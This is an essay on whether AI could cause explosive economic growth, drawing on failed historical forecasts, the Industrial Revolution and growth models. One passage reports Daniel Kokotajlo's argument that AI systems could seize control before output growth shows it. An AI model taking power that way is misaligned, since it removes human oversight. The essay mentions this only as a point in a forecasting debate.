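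The different versions of the story also rest on only two events, so they don't count as many separate failures. Davidson's imaginary forecasters have included hunter-gatherers, economists of a thousand years ago, economists in 1600 and people in 1750. All of them failed to foresee the Industrial Revolution, and the hunter-gatherers also failed to foresee farming.

This is a good reason to think that changes of growth regime are rare. It counts for less against someone who expects a change because of a specific new cause. Seven centuries without a change of regime are weak evidence about what steam engines will do if nobody had one during that time. The objection therefore has force against forecasts that AI will change growth only if AI resembles the many inventions that did not.

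### Electricity, cars and computers

Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu disagree about this in *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate from 2023. Clancy, an economist, points out that electricity, the chemical industry and computers each transformed the material world, yet American growth has stayed so close to 2% a year that their effects are hard to see on a chart. If AI is like these inventions, the best forecast is that it too will change how people live while growth stays about the same.

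The economist Tyler Cowen raised a similar doubt in Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?*, after reading a prediction that AI would lift American growth above 20% within ten years. In the fifty years after 1870, electricity, consumer goods and fast travel created what he calls an entirely different world. But the growth figures he has seen from that period look rather mediocre, and he knows of no extreme ones. He wonders whether the statistics can't adequately measure so many qualitative changes.

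Ordinary growth figures probably do miss some of the gains from new goods. If De Long's fourfold adjustment for these goods is about right, the figures understated growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year between 1800 and 2000. That is a large error when measured growth is 2%, but far too small to hide explosive growth. It also means AI could improve people's lives a great deal without much effect on recorded output.

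Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher on AI and growth, replies that none of these earlier inventions could do everything a worker does. Each took over a small part of production, and human engineers had to design the machines and reorganise the factories around them. This difference is central to Erdil and Besiroglu's case. If an AI system can do whatever a worker does, investment can increase the supply of labour. A company could always buy more lorries or generators, but it could not manufacture more drivers and engineers. With such AI it could manufacture substitutes for them, which might restart the ideas feedback loop.

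Clancy doubts that AI would break so sharply with the past. Machines have long replaced people, including dockworkers, assembly-line workers and the clerks who did calculations by hand. In principle, firms could have built as many of these machines as they liked. The displaced workers moved to other jobs and spending on research rose, but growth didn't speed up. On this view, even if machines do most tasks, the tasks left to people limit growth, which is the problem of bottlenecks.

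Besiroglu accepts that explosive growth probably requires automation to become much faster or to cover everything, and Clancy accepts that either could produce it. But their estimates are far apart. Assuming that AI can do the vast majority of human tasks, Besiroglu gives a 65% chance of growth at least ten times as fast as in the past century for a decade or more, and Clancy gives 10% to 20%. Besiroglu also put the chance of such AI arriving this century at about 80%. Together, his estimates imply about a 52% chance of explosive growth, close to the "about even" odds that Erdil and Besiroglu give.

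Both sides also worry about using economic models so far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. Clancy adds that past accelerations aren't usually attributed to a sudden influx of intelligence into the economy. This weakens both the Industrial Revolution and electricity as precedents for AI. The steady growth since 1870 is strong evidence that AI won't cause explosive growth if it remains a tool that makes workers more productive, but history contains no similar case if AI can replace workers altogether.

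### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

A forecaster can also go wrong by expecting too much change. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* that projected world population forward until it became infinite. They worked from 24 estimates of the population between about the year 1 and 1958. Crowding slows growth in most species, but the three suggested that because people can communicate and work together, a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster.

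The curve they fitted was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to one that population doubles each time the remaining time halves. When t reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the formula divides by zero. This is hyperbolic growth with a B of about 1.01 in the notation used for world output, nearly the same as in the model that Kremer published 33 years later.

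The fit was close, with estimates typically within about 7% of the curve and a margin of error for the final date of five and a half years either way. The paper also included its own version of the economist of 1400. According to its calculations, Charlemagne, using the population figures he could have had, would have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

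They didn't mean all of this literally. The forecast was conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, and von Foerster wanted to persuade people to limit births. The day they chose was also his 115th birthday, as Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out. But the curve was a serious summary of the past, and it predicted population well for some decades.

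The next table compares the formula's results with the actual population. The figure for 1400 is from McEvedy and Jones, most of the later ones are milestones from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), and the last is from StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
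| 1400 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | about 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | about 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| November 2022 | 45 | 8 |
| November 2025 | 179 | 8.2 |

The date has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then shrink slightly by the end of the century.

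According to the historian Alan MacEachern, as summarised in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), the formula was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts during the 1970s and 1980s. MacEachern says population fell below the formula's curve in about 1993, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still found population ahead in 1994. Population and the curve were close together around then, so a small difference in the data is enough to explain the disagreement.

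The growth rate had turned much earlier. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) puts its peak at just over 2% a year in 1963, a few years before the date that some other estimates give. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted by Popular Science, said that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The formula required growth of only about 1.6% in 1963, so population rose above the forecast. By 1987 the formula required 2.5%, more than the world has ever achieved, and by 2020 about 15%, when actual growth was below 1%. Anyone who judged the forecast in 1987 by the number of people alive would have thought it was doing very well, although the growth rate had peaked more than twenty years before.

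The margin of error measured how closely the 24 estimates followed the curve, so it did not include the chance that population would stop following it.

Experts still disagree about how foolish the forecast was. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that there was never any reason to expect such fast growth to last. Population had boomed because fewer children were dying, and death rates can fall only so far. Spears says specialists knew this in 1960. But most of them produced worse forecasts than von Foerster for the next twenty years or more. They understood the cause of the growth better and were right that it would slow, but this didn't help them predict how soon.

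Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer interviewed by Tiroler Tageszeitung, is less critical of the model. He thinks it may have captured a real feedback between population and knowledge, even though limits on how many children women can have would eventually have stopped it. In the same article, the economist Javier Birchenall blames the failure on treating a temporary pattern as a universal law. Comparing the case with AI, he says present rates of progress may be real and important without leading inevitably to endless acceleration.

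The comparison came up again in Vienna, where researchers marked the date with a conference on predictions of doom. Many participants were thinking about AI that improves itself ever faster, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). The mathematics of population growth and self-improving AI is similar, but population growth stopped accelerating because child mortality could fall only so far and people came to want smaller families. Neither cause applies to AI systems, which companies can copy as long as they have chips to run them, so a forecaster who expects AI progress to stop has to name a different limit.

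### Good reasons to expect faster growth in the 1960s

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that world output left its accelerating path at about the same time as population. He plotted how long the world economy took to double at each point in history. Until about 1960, the points lay near a straight line that, if extended, would reach a doubling time of zero, and so infinite growth, in the early twenty-first century. But after about 1960 the doubling time stopped shrinking. Like Davidson, Alexander attributes the break to the end of accelerating population growth and thinks that AI could restart the acceleration. He argues that tractors and other machines could do the work of extra farmhands but couldn't invent anything.

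The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks. Alexander measured time in years before 2020, on a scale that stretches out the most recent decades. A reader who redrew the graph to end in 2050 or 2100 found that a straight line could pass close to the latest points there too. The graph also left out periods when output fell. For an economist in 1400, measuring growth as 0.1% instead of 0.3% moves the date of infinite growth by about 1,200 years, although Alexander suggested that a Roman or a medieval observer would have arrived at roughly the same date. But the evidence that the acceleration ended doesn't depend on the graph, because output since 1960 has grown more slowly than Roodman's model predicts.

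Harford imagines an economist at the end of the 1960s who has better evidence than a growth curve. World population growth is near its peak, so there will be more geniuses than ever. More people are going to school and university. Computers are making calculation cheap, and engineers already use them to design better computers. Travel is getting faster and cheaper, and the internet is on the way. Few people would have found it absurd to predict that growth in the leading economies would soon double. Instead, American growth slumped after 1970, and Harford says it has been disappointing ever since.

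Harford's example is more awkward than von Foerster's for people who expect explosive growth from AI, because Harford's economist reasons from causes. Several of those causes also resemble the ones cited in current arguments about AI, especially computers that help design their successors. And the failed forecast was only of a doubling, while explosive growth means a tenfold rise.

Harford's example has the same weakness as the economist of 1400, though, because he invented the forecaster and chose the date knowing what came next. Ideas were also getting harder to find, which may have cancelled the gains from more researchers and better tools. Besiroglu's distinction applies too, since everything on the list made researchers more numerous or more productive, but nothing on it could do their whole job. The example is therefore stronger evidence against an explosion from AI that assists scientists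 than against one from AI that replaces them.

### The condition behind both failed forecasts

The economist of 1400 expected steady growth to continue and missed the acceleration that followed, while von Foerster expected growth to keep accelerating and missed the end of the acceleration. Both forecasts failed even though they closely fit a record of more than a thousand years and kept looking good for some time, about three centuries for the economist's and three decades for von Foerster's.

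Both forecasts also depended partly on extra output leading to population growth. While it did, this kept incomes flat, as the economist of 1400 expected, and let population growth speed up, as von Foerster's curve required. Once people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, neither pattern could continue.

Neither failure shows which way growth will go next. Anyone who cites 1400 as evidence that AI will cause explosive growth, or 1960 as evidence that it won't, is choosing a single famous mistake. Both examples make it harder to trust a curve on its own, including the flat line at 2%.

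A forecaster in 1960 could have done better by checking the condition directly. Birth rates in the leading economies had been falling since about 1880, so there were already eighty years of evidence that richer people have smaller families. This was hard to see in the world population total because death rates were falling quickly in poorer countries and the post-war baby boom had temporarily raised births in some rich ones.

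## Could people at the time have seen the Industrial Revolution coming?

A forecaster in 1960 could have checked whether richer families were still having more children. The economists who lived through the start of the Industrial Revolution similarly asked what growth depended on, and they concluded that a shortage of land would eventually stop it.

### Forecasts from 1696 to 1848

The nearest real counterpart to the economist of 1400 is Gregory King, an English herald who estimated the country's population in 1696. King thought the population had doubled over the previous 435 years and would probably take another 600 to double again, according to the editor's notes to Adam Smith's chapter *Of the Profits of Stock* on AdamSmithWorks. Doubling in 600 years means growing about 0.12% a year. At that rate, King's 5.5 million people would have become 6.6 million by 1851. England had 16.7 million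 by then, according to VoxEU.

In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith repeated the common opinion that Britain's population would take at least five hundred years to double. But he wrote that England's wealth had been growing "faster and faster" since the time of Henry VIII.

Smith expected growth to end because a country would run out of profitable ways to invest. As its capital increased, the owners would compete for the remaining opportunities and their profits would fall. He couldn't measure profits, so he used interest rates as a guide. The British government had been borrowing at 3% and the Dutch government at 2%, which suggested that Holland was richer and closer to the limit that its soil, climate and position allowed. In a country at that limit, wages and profits would both be low and output would stop rising. Smith didn't say when this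 would happen and thought that perhaps no country had yet reached the limit. China had stopped growing long before, but he thought its laws and institutions had held it below what its land could support.

Malthus made the limit stricter in 1798. He argued that unchecked population would multiply by the same factor each generation, while food production could at best rise by the same amount. That amount would be a shrinking percentage of total food production, so fast population growth could not last. In 1817 Ricardo argued that diminishing returns on the land, made worse by the need to farm poorer soil, would lower profits until further investment no longer paid, a point economists call the stationary state. He accepted that trade and technical progress could postpone it, according to HET Website, and *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth* says he saw foreign trade as the only effective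 escape.

John Stuart Mill, the leading British economist of the generation after Ricardo, still worried in 1848 that land would limit growth. The historian E. A. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, quotes Mill's argument that manufacturing, like farming, must eventually suffer from diminishing returns because its materials come from the land. Mill was less pessimistic than Ricardo, but he wrote this after British output had grown by about 2% a year for decades.

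Some people expected lasting improvement. Malthus wrote partly to answer two of them, William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, whose hopes depended more on human reason than on evidence about output. In 1830 the historian Thomas Macaulay predicted more specifically that by 1930 Britain would have fifty million people, better fed, clothed and housed than those of his day. He was roughly right, though he said many readers would think him insane. VoxEU dates a wider understanding to the generation of Karl Marx, who had good reason to expect output to keep rising quickly because growth had already been fast for decades.

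### An economy that depended on plants

Wrigley argues that the classical economists reasoned well about the economy they knew. He calls it an organic economy, because nearly all its food, materials and energy came from plants and animals. Wool required pasture, horses required fodder, and ironworks required woodland for charcoal. These all competed with food crops for land, so each expansion made the next one harder.

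The energy supply shows how tight this limit was. Plants capture less than half a per cent of the energy in sunlight. Wrigley estimates that all the plants in the United Kingdom could have supplied at most the energy of about 40 million tons of coal a year, and much of that energy would have been unusable. In 1913 British mines produced 287 million tons of coal, about seven times that maximum.

Coal contains energy that plants stored over hundreds of millions of years, so people could use far more energy each year than living plants could supply. Burning a ton of coal a year saved about a hectare of woodland. At first people used coal only for heat, in their homes and to boil salt and make bricks, and muscles still did most of the mechanical work. The steam engine removed the limit on mechanical work too, by turning heat into motion.

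Before coal became so important, England's growth closely resembled earlier growth in the Netherlands. By the 1670s only about 40% of Dutch workers were in farming, a share that England reached around 1800. The Dutch also had peat, a store of energy from old plants. Even so, their economy slowed in the late seventeenth century, and the share of people living in towns fell from 34% in 1700 to about 30% in 1800. A forecaster in 1776 looking for the country most like England would therefore have found one that had recently stopped advancing. Wrigley thinks the main question about the Industrial Revolution is why England's growth did not stop too.

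The energy argument explains how growth could continue, but removing a limit doesn't by itself make an economy grow. Wrigley acknowledges in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that a full account would also have to cover law, institutions and science, and says historians have no way to weigh such causes against each other. So it is fair to say the economists identified a real limit and wrongly took it to be permanent, but harder to say that coal alone proved them wrong.

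### How slow the change was

Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by only about 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1820. At that rate, output rose by about 35% over a sixty-year life, and most of the increase went to supporting a larger population.

Growth per person in Britain was not much more noticeable. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831. In 1985 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, using better data and different assumptions, reduced this to 29%. Estimates of output in the mid-nineteenth century hardly changed, so slower growth implied that Britain had started out richer. Crafts's growth rates imply that total output in 1760 was about 60% larger than Deane and Cole had supposed.

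| Period | Growth of British output per head, Crafts's 1985 estimates (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.31 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.01 |
| 1780–1801 | 0.35 |
| 1801–1831 | 0.52 |

By these figures, Smith published his book during two decades of almost no growth per person, so perfect national accounts would have made him more pessimistic.

Crafts and C. Knick Harley restated the case for slow growth in 1992. Crafts later reassessed their view and found that it still held in most important respects, although in the 1980s they had underestimated how fast output per worker in industry grew.

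Cotton and iron grew much faster than the rest of the economy, but at first they were too small to raise total growth much. Wrigley cites an example from Mokyr in which a modern sector makes up 10% of the economy and grows by 4% a year, while everything else grows by 1%. Total growth starts at 1.3% and reaches only 2.5% after about 75 years, when the modern sector makes up half of the economy. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reports Crafts's similar finding that steam brought large gains only after 1830 because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy.

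People could therefore have seen the change earlier in figures for a single industry. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) fits trends to yearly estimates that begin in 1270. Trend growth in industrial output rose from 0.67% to 2.66% a year after 1781. Growth in total output also rose after 1781, mainly because the population was growing faster. Growth in output per person did not rise until after 1822, about forty years later.

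These dates are less certain than they look. Crafts and Mills chose the breaks by eye, starting from an earlier account of the period. Another team applied a statistical method to the figures for output per person and put the breaks at 1582 and 1853. Even people who noticed that an industry was growing quickly could not have known from that alone that the whole economy would follow. Dutch brewing, brickmaking and sugar refining had also flourished, but no industrial revolution followed.

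### How long a change takes to show

A simple calculation shows how hard it is to detect a small change in growth, even with good records. Suppose that yearly growth varies randomly around its average, with a standard deviation of σ percentage points. The average then rises by Δ points. Over n years, the random error in the measured average shrinks to σ/√n. A common rule treats a change as real if it is at least twice as large as this error:

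Δ ≥ 2σ/√n

Solving for n gives

n ≥ (2σ/Δ)²

If σ is 5 and Δ is 0.5, an observer needs 400 years of data. If σ is 2, which is closer to a modern economy, and growth jumps by 27 points, from 3% to 30%, the formula gives about eight days, so the first annual figure would be enough. With the same σ, a half-point rise would still take 64 years to detect.

The formula understates how long a real observer would need, because it assumes accurate figures for every year, a known date for the change, an exactly known old average and no change in how much growth varies. Even under these assumptions, the change has only a 50% chance of passing the test after n years, and raising that chance to about 98% takes four times as long. An observer who repeats the test every year will also get more false alarms.

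A σ of 5 is realistic for Britain before modern growth. In the model that Crafts and Mills fitted to output per person, the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of about 5.5%. But the formula also assumes that each year's growth is independent of growth in earlier years, and their results conflict with this. They found that output usually moved back towards its trend after a shock, so a partial recovery often followed a bad year.

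This makes a lasting change much easier to detect. Their model implies that output per person was typically about 7% above or below its trend, so a gap of 14% would be a clear sign that the trend had changed. If growth rises by half a percentage point, output moves 14% above the old trend in about 28 years, compared with 484 years under the original formula with σ at 5.5.

The next table applies both methods to the changes that Crafts and Mills found.

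| British series | Trend growth before and after (% a year) | Last year of the old trend | Years to detect if shocks last | Years to detect if shocks fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | 0.67 to 2.66 | 1781 | 34 | about 10 |
| Total output | 0.60 to 2.04 | 1781 | 58 | about 10 |
| Output per person | 0.27 to 1.03 | 1822 | 209 | about 18 |

For output per person, the two methods give dates of about 1840 and 2031. The 2031 date is clearly too late, since by the twentieth century it was obvious without a statistical test that Britain had become richer. The 1840 date is too early, because it relies on a trend that scholars reconstructed long afterwards and that people at the time could not have seen. For industrial output between 1782 and 1851, the evidence that shocks faded is also weaker and depends on fitting a curved trend.

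Crafts and Mills also tried a method that lets the trend change gradually. Its margins of error were so wide that the usual test could not distinguish trend growth from zero even in the late nineteenth century. They reject that conclusion and prefer fixed trends with a few breaks. Even with more than six centuries of data, the choice of method can determine whether the Industrial Revolution shows up in the results.

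### The dispute about 1700

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, published at the end of 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people rely too much on world output to judge AI progress. He notes that on a graph of world output, the years around 1700 look much like the centuries before, yet European powers already ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. Kokotajlo thinks the decisive shift in power happened before output showed anything unusual, and that AI systems could likewise take control before growth speeds up.

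A reader replied that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by 1700. The population of the United Kingdom grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Even 0.14% was fast by earlier standards, because the world's population could not have grown at that rate for the thousands of years before.

Kokotajlo answered that world output had grown by more than 0.14% a year in several earlier centuries, and that someone living before 1700 could reasonably have attributed the recent growth to recovery from disasters and to chance. The reader objected that the period from 1000 to 1500 included the disasters as well as the recovery, so recovery could not explain its high average growth. Kokotajlo accepted that output in the leading countries is a better guide than the world total, and concluded that the Industrial Revolution supported part of his argument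 less than he had thought.

The British population figures are weaker evidence than the reader suggests, because much of the growth after 1500 replaced people lost to the plague. In the estimates Crafts and Mills use, England's population rose only about 10%, from 4.7 million in the early fourteenth century to 5.2 million in 1700, but output per person roughly doubled. England had become unusual by 1700, and this is clearer from its income than from its population.

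Kokotajlo's case is stronger for the world as a whole. In De Long's series, world output grew by 0.40% a year between 1650 and 1700, up from 0.12% a year in the previous fifty years. Fifty years of faster growth would not have convinced a careful observer, especially since nobody at the time had these figures.

Even someone who watched only England, noticed the acceleration in growth in 1700 and expected it to continue would have been wrong. Crafts and Mills find that output per person grew by 0.84% a year from 1663 to 1707, then by 0.27% a year for more than a century.

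### What else people could have watched

Coal was the earliest sign that the limit set by land was weakening. The table uses Wrigley's estimates for England and Wales, as published by VoxEU. Growth rates are calculated between the middle of each decade and the middle of the one in the row above.

| Decade | Coal's share of energy use | Growth of coal use since the previous row (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
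| 1561–70 | 11% | |
| 1600–09 | 19% | 1.9 |
| 1650–59 | 33% | 2.0 |
| 1700–09 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 1750–59 | 61% | 1.0 |
| 1800–09 | 79% | 2.2 |
| 1850–59 | 92% | 2.9 |

People in 1700 didn't have these estimates, but they could see the coal trade. By the end of the seventeenth century, roughly half the tonnage of England's merchant fleet carried coal, much of it from the Tyne to London. The growth rate would have been a poor guide, because it fell over the century before 1750. Coal's share of energy was a better guide, because it rose throughout that period and showed how far coal had replaced plants as fuel.

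Farming and towns also changed early. The number of people working on English farms hardly changed between 1600 and 1800, while the population more than doubled and the country still grew most of its own food. In the second half of the eighteenth century, England had only 8% of Europe's people but accounted for about 70% of its urban growth. These changes showed that English farming had become very productive, but they did not show that growth would last, since the Dutch economy had stalled after much the same changes.

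Population growth did not provide a direct test of the classical theory until later. England's underlying rate of population growth rose from zero in the late seventeenth century to about 1.7% a year by the early nineteenth, fast enough to double the population in just over forty years. Bouscasse and colleagues used the Black Death to estimate how wages respond to the number of workers. Their estimate implies that doubling the workforce would have cut wages by about 38% if productivity had not improved. Instead, output per head kept rising slowly.

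Anyone could have begun this check after the first British census in 1801, and by the 1820s there were three censuses to compare. The result would not have been conclusive at first, because a Malthusian economy can support extra people for a while before incomes fall. But each further decade of fast population growth without a fall in living standards made Malthusian theory harder to defend. This evidence appeared before output per person clearly rose, and it tested the reason for expecting growth to end.

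The full importance of coal is clear only in hindsight. In 1700 it was a cheap substitute for firewood, and nobody could have predicted from the amount burned that engines would later use it to replace muscle power. When Adam Smith wrote, steam engines were already pumping water out of mines and coal supplied more than 60% of England's energy, but he and the economists who followed him still treated land as the final limit on growth.

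## Could AI remove the limit that labour sets on growth?

The classical economists thought land would limit growth, but coal eased that limit. Labour may now limit growth in the same way. Firms can build more machines as output grows, but people no longer have more children as they get richer. If AI could do people's work, it would remove this limit. The case of 1400 would then be better evidence about AI than it would be if AI were just another useful invention.

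The parallel between land and labour is inexact. Coal never fully replaced land, because crops still needed fields. Labour also isn't fixed as land is, since the number of workers kept rising long after births stopped following income. Nor can we use the parallel to estimate how much faster growth would become, because Hansen and Prescott's model includes a method of production that works without land, but not one that works without labour. Other economists have tried to work out what production without labour would do.

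### Machines that can do all the work

Economists often write output in the form that Hansen and Prescott used for the Solow method:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

where K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is labour, A is the level of technology, and α measures how much capital matters. In rich countries α is about one third. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, because the same workers have to run twice as many machines.

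Suppose a country invests 20% of its output each year, 5% of its machines wear out each year, and its machines are worth two and a half years' output. Investment adds 8% to the stock of machines and wear removes 5%, so the stock grows by 3%. But output grows more slowly than the stock, so investment adds a smaller percentage to the stock every year. Growth fades as the value of the machines approaches four years' output, the level at which investment only replaces the machines that wear out. At that level, the country has twice as many machines as it started with and 26% more output. Any further growth has to come from better technology or more workers.

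Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of a long process in which machines take over tasks from people. (The Joneses are Ben and Charles, whose views on AI appeared earlier.) In the simplest model they discuss, each task that machines take over raises α, and long-run growth in output per worker is

g / (1 − α)

where g is the growth rate of technology. If g is 1.3%, output per worker grows by about 2% a year when α is one third, 4% when it is two thirds and 13% when it is nine tenths.

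If machines can do everything, α reaches one and labour drops out:

Y = A × K

The growth rate is then s × A − δ, where s is the share of output people invest and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. With the numbers above, this is 3% a year, and it no longer falls over time. So removing the labour limit doesn't by itself make growth explosive. For 30% growth at the same rate of investment, machines would have to produce output equal to their own value in about seven months, instead of two and a half years.

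Better technology could bring that about. The 2019 version of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* shows that if A rises at a steady rate, the growth rate of output keeps increasing. If A grows by 2% a year in the same example, output grows by 5% at first, 13% after 35 years and 29% after 70. If AI also does all the research, A rises faster as the stock of machines grows, and output in the model can become infinite at a finite date, by which the model must fail, as with Roodman's curve.

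### When progress outruns the difficulty of research

Whether AI research would produce this runaway growth depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu give the condition in a model where AI can replace workers:

Y = A × K^β

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

Here K includes AI workers and I is spending on research. The number φ measures how much harder research gets as technology advances, λ measures how much extra spending helps, and β measures how output responds when all physical inputs grow together.

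For technology to keep growing at a steady rate, I^λ must rise as fast as A^φ. In the long run, A is therefore roughly proportional to I^(λ/φ). If research spending rises in line with the economy, doubling K raises output by 2^β directly and by a further 2^(λ/φ) through better technology. Growth accelerates if these gains together more than double output, which requires

λ/φ + β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ in the American economy, so doubling research eventually improves technology by about 25%. If people still do the work, only ordinary capital responds to investment and β is about one third. The sum of β and λ/φ is then 0.65, and growth can't accelerate by this route. If AI does the work, β is close to one, the sum is about 1.32, and doubling machines and research multiplies output by about two and a half. The sum exceeds one, as acceleration requires, for any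 β above 0.68.

That leaves a wide margin, but the 0.32 comes from a period of fairly steady growth when people did the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists, as work still to be done, measuring the return to research outside such steady conditions. Erdil and Besiroglu also accept that institutions may matter more for growth than the theory allows, in which case a larger workforce would raise growth by less.

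### The price of an AI worker

Erdil and Besiroglu's next argument needs no new technology at all. Economies that depend on human workers can't easily outgrow their populations by much, and populations rarely grow by more than about 3% a year. Factories might add AI workers far faster. In a model where labour has a weight of 0.7 and people invest a share s of output, growth passes 30% a year if the cost of building an AI worker is below

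$150,000 × s^(10/7)

At an investment rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate that the actual cost, once the software exists, is also about $15,000. They assume that such a system needs as much computation as a human brain, which they put at 10^15 operations a second, and price that computation on the hardware of the time.

The close match is partly luck. If the brain does ten times as much computation as assumed, which is also within the range of estimates, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and society would have to invest its whole output to reach 30%. But they cite hardware prices halving every two and a half years, which would cut the cost tenfold in about eight years. The estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies and the rise in chip prices that a rush to build AI workers would cause. They calculate that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about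 100 million such workers, compared with a human workforce of 3.6 billion.

Another objection is that AI workers would add output without adding consumers. A world with twice as many people could produce twice as much by making the same goods for more consumers. With AI workers, each person would have to keep consuming more, which may be harder to achieve without new inventions. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this objection has some force, but reply, much as Davidson did, that most people could consume far more of what the rich already buy.

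### Tasks that machines can't do

All these results assume that AI can do everything, or nearly everything. Aghion and colleagues also asked what happens while some tasks still need people. They started from a failure of the simple model, which predicts that growth and capital's share of income rise as machines take over more tasks. Both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, despite a great deal of automation.

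They explain this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. If it is one or more, an unlimited supply of some tasks makes total output unlimited. If it is below one, every task is essential, and the scarce ones hold back the rest. Output is then

Y = A × (average of Y_i^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

where Y_i is the amount of task i, ρ is negative, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ).

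With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the economy behaves like a job with ten equally long steps that a team does one after another. If a machine does five of the steps instantly and for free, the job takes half as long, so output doubles. If it does nine, output rises tenfold. Output can't rise further until someone speeds up the last step.

This calculation leaves the displaced workers idle, but Erdil and Besiroglu let them move to the remaining tasks. In the example, the last step then has ten times as many workers and takes a tenth of the time, so output rises a hundredfold. The table shows both versions for three elasticities. Each figure is the factor by which output rises when machines do the given share of tasks for free.

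| Elasticity | Half of tasks, workers stay idle | Half of tasks, workers move | 90% of tasks, workers stay idle | 90% of tasks, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 35 | 345 |

Real workers would fall between the two, since an accountant can't become an electrician overnight. The gains are also one-off, so their effect on annual growth depends on how long they take. A hundredfold rise means average growth of 30% a year if it takes about 18 years, and under 5% if it takes a century.

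Bottlenecks can also turn rapid automation into steady growth. When machines take over a task, its product gets cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, as happened with food. Spending shifts to whatever still needs human labour, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and labour keeps about two thirds of all income even as people do a vanishing share of the tasks. This fits the modern record and shows how AI could take over more and more tasks without growth speeding up.

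Charles Jones gives the example of inverting matrices (large tables of numbers) in research. A computer does this almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of such essential tasks.

### GATE: a fast transition

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a larger model that combines these ideas with estimates of how AI develops. In the model, investment pays for chips and better algorithms. Developers use the computing power to train systems that can do more tasks and to run more copies of them. The copies raise output, and part of that output pays for more AI.

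The model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at about 0.61, based on estimates for whole economies. By default, displaced workers move freely to other tasks, and AI can perform any task once training runs are large enough. The model treats physical work like any other work, so robotics imposes no separate limit. It also omits progress in all other technologies, which makes its projected growth slower.

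*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in its default simulation may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho then changed the model so that investors were uncertain how far automation could go, the incentive to invest in research was weaker, and displaced workers could not change tasks. With these changes, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive close to full automation.

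Automating 30% of tasks can have such a large effect on growth, even though tasks are bottlenecks for one another, because machines take over the tasks very quickly in the model. They do about 10% of tasks at the start. Under the model's equations, raising that share to 30% increases output by at most about half before other capital has time to grow, equivalent to a little over two years of growth at 20%. The same progress spread over twenty years would add only about 2% a year.

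The speed comes from enormous investment. The model assumes a single planner who can foresee the benefits of automation, and this planner's best choice is to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Potlogea and Ho contrast this with plans for $500 billion of AI infrastructure, then among the largest announced. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they say investors may see problems the model leaves out. They call the default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI says the model's results are not Epoch's own forecasts. GATE is useful evidence that bottlenecks needn't prevent explosive growth, but much weaker evidence about when such growth would begin.

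### Jones and Tonetti: a slow transition

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, start from the history of automation instead. They estimate that since 1950, machines in American business have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation therefore raises productivity mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950, later productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower.

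These estimates come from ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. Its answers imply that machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If machines actually took over tasks half as fast, their advantage shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, so the central result depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers.

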